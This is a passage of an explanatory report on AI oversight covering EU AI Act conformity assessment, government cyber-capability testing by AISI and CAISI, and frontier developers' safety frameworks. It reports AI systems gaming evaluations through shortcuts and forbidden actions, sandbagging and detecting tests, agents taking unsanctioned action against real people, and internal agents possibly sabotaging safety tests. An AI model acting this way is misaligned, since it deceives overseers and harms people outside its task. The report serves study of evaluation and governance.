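Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the provider's system for designing, developing and testing its AI and the technical documentation of the particular product (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 7 Conformity Based on Assessment of the Quality Management System*). The provider applies for both examinations and must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot try several assessors at once.

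The assessors start with documents. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7* page, they then get full access to the training, validation and testing data sets where this is relevant and necessary for their task. If the documents leave doubts, they can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If they are not satisfied with the provider's tests, they must carry out adequate tests themselves.

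The notified body can access the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training), only if it makes a reasoned request and shows that it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity. This protects trade secrets, and in many cases the assessors won't need the parameters. For example, they can test a face-recognition product by showing it faces. The parameters matter more when assessors suspect a fault that ordinary tests would miss, such as a hidden response to a rare input. However, a provider that rents its model from another company may have no parameters to hand over.

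If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for an Annex III system or five for an Annex I system. The notified body then audits the quality management system periodically and may retest the product during those audits. If the product fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

The Omnibus also made quality management a firmer part of the assessment of Annex I products. Software that reads X-rays, for example, already needs an assessment under medical-device law. That assessment must now also cover the quality management system required by the AI Act, and the assessor has the same powers to demand data, tests and, as a last resort, the model.

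### A verdict about a product, from evidence about a process

In both procedures, most of the evidence describes how the provider made the product. Only one of the three checks in Annex VI covers whether the product meets the requirements, and the provider does it by reading its own technical documentation. The other two cover the quality management system and whether the development process matches that documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body can run its own tests if the provider's testing is inadequate.

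The file contains direct evidence about the product, because Articles 9 and 15 require testing and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires dated and signed test reports. These reports are only as informative as the tests they describe. A vendor could test its hiring tool on a thousand tidy CVs in English, describe the test set accurately, and learn very little about how the tool handles applicants who write in Portuguese. A competent assessor would object, but under Annex VI the vendor carries out the assessment itself.

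Examining the process is useful because nobody can test a language model on every CV it will be given, and records of how a company chose its data can reveal a weakness that a test would miss. But a company can keep good records and still make a bad product. In the French breast-implant scandal, for example, a notified body had approved the manufacturer's quality system. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for regulating management applies here too, although the AI Act also sets product requirements and legal penalties.

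### The first harmonised standard

So far, providers have only one standard cited in the Official Journal to work with, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October.

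The October 2025 draft of this standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains "quality" in an unusual way, as meeting every duty that the AI Act places on a provider. A hiring tool that keeps no logs has a quality problem in this sense even if every customer loves it, whereas one that customers find slow and ugly may not.

The main difference between the draft EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 is that the draft's objective is set by law, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives. The draft also ties the management system to one or more specific AI systems that the provider intends to sell or put into use. Its clauses cover design, verification, changes, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They require the provider to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex describes how to consult people whose rights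 the system might affect.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have some of the necessary procedures, and another annex of the draft shows how the two standards correspond. The company would still have to work out which legal duties apply to each product, a question ISO/IEC 42001 leaves much more open than the draft does.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17, which covers quality management. The presumption of conformity therefore helps a vendor show that it has the right procedures for testing accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the tool is accurate enough for Article 15 or that its data meet Article 10. A vendor doesn't need a certificate from anyone to follow the standard.

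### The standards still to come

The standards for the product itself are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which bears on Article 9, went out to the national standards bodies as a draft for comment in May. iTeh Standards, a retailer, lists July drafts of *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is finished and the Commission has cited it. Products that meet the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

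A company that sells face recognition can assess its own product under Annex VI only if it follows standards or common specifications for the system itself. EN 18286 is not such a standard, so the company will need a notified body until suitable standards or specifications are available. Outsiders may well examine fewer products before sale once the standards are complete.

These standards will define words like "appropriate" in terms a company can check, so it matters who writes them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on how openly the standards bodies write them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

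### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The definition, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers changes made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. Such a change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

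Suppose the vendor replaces its language model with a newer one. The change need not be substantial if the original assessment covered the replacement and included tests that the new model had to pass. If the assessment did not cover the switch, and the error rate for one group of applicants rose, the change is almost certainly substantial. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation also do not count as substantial.

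The employer can trigger the rule too. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 65 is probably ordinary use if the instructions allow it. Adapting the tool to decide which existing employees to dismiss would give it a new purpose, and the employer would take over the provider's duties for the modified system. The vendor would have to cooperate and give the employer the information it needs.

Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. Under Annex VI, the provider makes that decision itself and has an incentive to conclude that a change was minor. Language-model products change so often that the decision comes up several times a year.

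### The new timetable

The original Act would have applied these rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union cites the late arrival of standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, as the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

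A provider that sold the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until the design changes significantly. For example, a vendor that launched its tool in November 2027 could avoid the requirements until it made such a change, which most AI vendors would do before long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

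Notified bodies, which assess the products, also need time to be designated. Each must show a national authority that it is independent and technically competent, and other member states and the Commission can object to its designation. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes that define what each body may assess. A body that assesses face recognition would need one code for remote biometric identification and another for systems that process images and video. The list has no code for hiring as a use, because no notified body has to assess hiring tools.

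Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can start to assess the AI in them under their existing approval, if earlier checks covered their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules apply to their products about six months later, in August 2028, so a body that applies close to the deadline may not be designated in time. The amending regulation is also unclear about whether a body can keep assessing under its existing approval during those months. Its preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it before August 2028, but the article itself sets only a deadline for applying.

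### Is self-assessment enough?

The main criticism of the procedure is that most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products. A vendor of hiring tools wants to start selling, and the people most likely to suffer from a bad tool are job applicants, who are not its customers. The vendor also decides whether an exemption applies, what level of accuracy is appropriate and whether a later change is substantial. If it makes all these decisions in its own favour, perhaps sincerely, nobody outside the company has to check them before the tool goes on the market.

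According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but much less of the risks in areas like employment. Assessment by a notified body doesn't guarantee rigour either, because the provider usually chooses and pays the body, and much of what it reads is the provider's own documentation.

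Defenders of self-assessment also argue that the prospect of inspection after the sale gives providers reason to check their own products honestly. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and data sets and, if those prove insufficient, the source code. They can order a provider to correct or withdraw a product, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Anyone can complain to these authorities, and equality bodies can obtain a provider's documentation through them.

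The strength of that reason depends on the chance of an inspection. An authority can't examine every hiring tool, so it will rely partly on complaints, and a rejected applicant generally sees only the rejection. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation, but a single explanation rarely reveals a pattern across thousands of applications. The argument is weaker still, at least for the first few years, because national authorities were created late, which is one of the Omnibus's reasons for delay.

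Product liability puts the most pressure on makers of products like medical devices, many of which a notified body already examines, and much less on vendors who assess themselves. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination or losing out on a job. A rejected job applicant would normally have to sue the employer under equality law instead.

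Article 43 allows the Commission to extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to hiring tools and the other Annex III systems without a new act of Parliament and Council. It can do so after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

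## What do government institutes measure when they test a model?

Government institutes mainly measure what a model can do when competent people try to get the most out of it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In the running example, an institute might test the developer's language model months before the vendor builds it into a hiring tool, but its tests would not measure how the tool ranks applicants.

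Two of the best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US government has since renamed. AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Much of what the two institutes published in 2026 concerns cyberattacks, where a tester can check fairly easily whether the model succeeded.

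### From a threat to a score

A capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and with what help. Suppose a criminal with little technical skill has stolen one employee's password and tells an AI model to take over the rest of the company's network. Evaluators would want to know how far the model gets without expert help. If the criminal employs skilled hackers, they would want to know how much more the hackers achieve with the model than without it. Evaluators call this difference uplift, and measuring it usually requires a trial in which some people have the model and others don't. The methods are still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is accepting comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22 February 2027.

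The evaluators then turn the threat into tasks. Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. There are 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to combine many skills in the right order. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one range, The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path.

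A model can be good at the separate skills and still struggle to carry out a long attack. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

Evaluators then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called **elicitation**. They write the instructions, give the model tools such as a command line, and build software that lets it act, read the result and try again. They also decide how many tokens (short pieces of text) it can use before they stop the run. Where they can, they ask the developer to switch off the safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network gets the same score as one that can't.

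Some tests only check whether the model found a string of text, called a flag, hidden in the target computer. Others give partial credit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, a model can earn credit for several stages, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. Because of this partial credit, the average score can mislead. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% but reached the final stage on none of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable US models reached it on an average of 20.

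A human baseline helps interpret the score. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. AISI also reports "time horizons", which convert a model's results into the length of the tasks it can complete. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's narrow suite.

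The institutes mostly leave thresholds to developers, who write them into their own frontier AI frameworks, and compare models with each other instead.

The last step is the report, which should state the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and how the test differs from real life. UK AISI and CAISI explain that The Last Ones has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route in. Guidance on reporting is also recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also a draft, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Another NIST publication, covered in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, separates a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar questions. The expected score is more uncertain, because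 a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

### Zero successes in 60 attempts

Suppose evaluators give a model 60 independent attempts at an attack and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

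If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, evaluators can roughly estimate the upper limit on its success rate by dividing three by the number of attempts. They can be fairly confident that the model succeeds less than about 5% of the time, but they can't rule out a rate of 1%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 60 attempts with a probability of 0.99^60, or about 55%. If people then made 10,000 attempts with it, about 100 would succeed.

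| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

How much a 1% success rate matters depends on the price of each attempt and whether failures are detected. An attacker would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At $200 each, these would cost $60,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. But if every failure sets off an alarm, the attacker may be stopped long before the 300th attempt.

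The same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 7% for Kimi K3, which succeeded in 0 of 41 attempts. This figure needs more careful interpretation because the attempts targeted different vulnerabilities in the same piece of software. It would be a poor guide to Kimi K3's chances against other software, such as an email server.

A few successes can be just as hard to interpret. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself. But the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether it would almost always fail or succeed nearly half the time.

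These calculations apply only to the conditions of the test. If the evaluators gave the model poor instructions, repeating the test another thousand times would give them a more precise estimate of its performance with those instructions, but not of what it could do with better ones.

### Why a result is usually a lower bound

A model that completes an attack in a fair test is capable of that attack, but if it fails, the evaluators may be at fault. People outside the institute may have more time and money or a better approach, and they can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

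In tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, published in March 2026, AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. An attacker needs no special skill to raise the limit, only the money for a longer run. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. A fixed limit may also hide some of the progress from one model to the next, if newer models make better use of long runs.

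Small changes to the instructions also affect scores. In mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai, that asked only for an explanation, a final answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

The lower bound applies to the model as the institute tested it, often without its usual safeguards. A member of the public who asks the same model for help with an attack may get a refusal. The result is most relevant to people who can get around the safeguards, people who steal the model, and the developer's own staff.

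Testing a model at full strength can also be dangerous. AISI gives models access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of these tests in July 2026.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects a test. It might deliberately do badly (called sandbagging), for instance because it has learned that a high score could lead to restrictions. Failure in the test would then be weak evidence of failure elsewhere, and the 5% bound from 60 attempts would no longer hold for real use.

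Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

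A test environment can also reveal a lot about the institute running it. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Neither study shows that a model used what it knew to lower its score. In an exercise published in December 2025, AISI tested whether evaluators would notice if one did. One team trained a set of models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried ten methods of finding those models but couldn't reliably identify them. Training a model briefly on a correct solution recovered the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had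 been hiding anything. Because the researchers built in the sandbagging, the exercise doesn't measure how common it is. It does suggest that evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers may miss it.

### When a score is too high

Other faults inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The five models it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, all used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions to find the flags, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If a model finds a flag in a file that the evaluators forgot to delete, the scoring program records a successful attack even though the model didn't carry one out.

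It isn't always clear how to count such cases, because a real intruder wouldn't follow the rules either, and finding a way around a task may be the ability that worries people. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to decide, which takes a long time when one run can use 100 million tokens. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, to help them find the parts worth checking.

Models can also score well on public tests because they saw the questions or answers in training. A cyber range without defenders may make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a company whose security staff are watching. A score is therefore a safe lower bound on a model's ability only for the task the evaluators set, and only after they have checked that the successes were real.

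### AISI's hardest cyber range

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate route in, so a model has to find a weakness that its designers didn't intend. On 1 December, the institute published the results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

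| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

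GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78%. This is strong evidence about Zero Energy, but it comes from one simulated network, and other well-defended networks may be harder. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in the test, so anyone relying on the result should read AISI's technical report as well as the headline figures.

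The result also makes Zero Energy less useful for measuring progress. If the next model also solves it in every run, AISI can compare the two models only by time and cost. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covered a wider range of abilities. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's cooperation. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's reported scores to check its set-up.

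The table gives some of CAISI's results, in per cent. CAISI tested the three American models with their system-level safeguards (the filters that developers place around a model) disabled, but did not remove the refusals trained into the models themselves.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on V8) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
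| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. GLM-5.2's training data may have included material from the public test, though PortBench may also separate strong models better. On GPQA Diamond, all four models score above 90%, so there is little room for a gap.

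To combine the results, CAISI uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about 91%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI had found a gap of about eight months for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.

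CAISI separately tested the safeguards in the published version of GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without giving a reason. Its refusals offer limited protection because people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Exact scores depend on the test set-up, so comparing them across reports can be misleading. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment but 24.4% in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 later that month, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

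### Who can get access to a model

CAISI could download GLM-5.2, but the developers of most leading models don't publish the parameters. To test one of those models before release, or without its safeguards, a government needs the developer's agreement or the power to compel it.

| | UK AISI | US centre | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of testing | To find risks to national security and public safety | To find national security risks and compare US and foreign models | To check compliance with the AI Act and investigate systemic risks |
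| Access to closed models | By agreement | By agreement | By a binding request |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | No penalty | A fine |

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. It has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These agreements have given it access to models before release and to versions without safeguards, both of which it needed for the Zero Energy test. But a developer can withdraw if it dislikes the terms or the findings.

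The American centre, now called CAISSI, also relies on voluntary agreements. The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page says that the centre leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for security weaknesses in foreign systems. Some of its duties are commercial and diplomatic, because it represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

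An executive order of 2 June 2026 adds classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities to American testing. It also provides for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. Classifying the benchmarks makes a model less likely to have seen the tasks in training and keeps attack methods away from criminals, but outsiders can't check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the order, arguing that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith".

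Even the unclassified results have become harder to see. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials said anonymously that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

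The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. A provider that refuses access risks a fine as large as those for high-risk products.

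The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the weights (the model's learned parameters), the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state while using it. This access can include every level that the provider gives its own employees, as long as it is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A notified body, by contrast, can get a model's parameters only as a last resort.

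This level of access would help with several of the problems above. Evaluators with the weights could train a model on correct solutions to see whether it had been hiding an ability. They could also choose their own token limits and run the model without its outer safeguards. The regulation lets the Commission require a provider to stop logging the Commission's access where necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could learn the questions from the logs and prepare its next model for them.

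Under the regulation, the Commission must also judge outside experts' independence by considering whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with it over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert they think fails the Act's criteria. These rules could exclude some of the most experienced testers, since many have worked for the companies whose models they would examine.

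The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, there was no public sign that it had used Article 92 to compel access to a model, though it could have requested access without announcing it. The article also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access.

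## What do frontier developers assess, and what do outside auditors check?

A developer's frontier AI framework lists the dangerous capabilities to look for, the safeguards each one requires, and the people who decide whether to go ahead. At first, these frameworks mainly covered models being prepared for release. Developers now also assess how their own staff use a model, how well they protect it from theft, and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. An outside auditor may check whether a developer's conclusion about risk is right, or only whether the developer followed its own framework.

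### From a threshold to a release decision

In a framework, a developer starts with a harm and works back to the capability that would make it possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic tests any model that might have this ability. If a model does have it, the company maintains protections, including filters on dangerous conversations, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Executives then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

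Writing the rule before testing the model makes it harder to explain away a bad result when a launch is near. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor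 is close behind.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this leaves only goals and soft commitments, and that Anthropic judges its own arguments for a model's safety. Anthropic partly concedes the second point. Its policy says third parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

Even a precise threshold leaves room for judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Because progress multiplies from year to year, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms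 each improve threefold in a normal year:

Normal rate: 3 × 3 = 9 times per year

Double rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times per year

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card (a technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

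When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows such a pause, but meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require one.

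### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The table uses Anthropic's current version, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Capabilities with thresholds | Help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment |
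| What crossing a threshold calls for | The safeguards in the company's plan, and a public account of the risk | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Security measures, and a safety case before release |
| Use inside the company | Risk reports cover internal models that add significantly to the risk | Safeguards apply before release at "Critical" | A safety case for large-scale internal use at some levels of AI-research capability |
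| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Company governance bodies |

The companies set different thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "Critical" level, which a model can reach by making progress about five times as fast as in 2024, for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, although the two companies use different baselines. If research sped up threefold at both companies, Anthropic might have to declare that it had crossed its threshold while OpenAI might not.

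OpenAI and Anthropic also treat cybersecurity differently. It is one of OpenAI's main categories, but Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds this omission odd but accepts that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough for a policy about the worst harms.

OpenAI has since extended its rules for the earlier stages of a model's life cycle. In November 2026, it announced that a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It also introduced safety cases.

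### Why the model is no longer enough

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. Developers let AI agents write code, run experiments and help train the next model. An agent with these permissions could, in principle, plant a fault in its successor's training data or alter the results of a safety test. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models mainly concerns this possibility. Anthropic uses "misaligned" to mean, roughly, that something in the model's processing is unethical, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model, and could affect its behaviour.

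A capability test can show whether the model can carry out such sabotage. To estimate the chance of success, an assessor also needs to know which computers the agents can reach, who reviews their code and how much of their activity is monitored. These are facts about the company, and they can change while the model stays the same.

A check tied to release can also miss a model that is only used internally. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Model 2, which the company planned to use only in this way. Anthropic described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which it had released, according to thezvi. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

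METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried assessing companies in this wider sense. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that periodic assessments of a whole company looked more promising than assessments of single models at release.

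### Risk reports and safety cases

A safety case combines test scores, security measures and facts about monitoring into an argument for one conclusion. It starts with a claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For biological weapons, the developer might argue that the model gives little useful help, that filters block most of the help it could give, and that nobody is likely to steal the model and remove the filters. Readers can then see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge them.

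A risk report describes a company's risks at a particular date and may contain several such arguments. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each must describe the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, and the safeguards and how well they work, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also report any noteworthy departures from the practices it described last time. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors.

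Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment that works much like a safety case. It divides the problem into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

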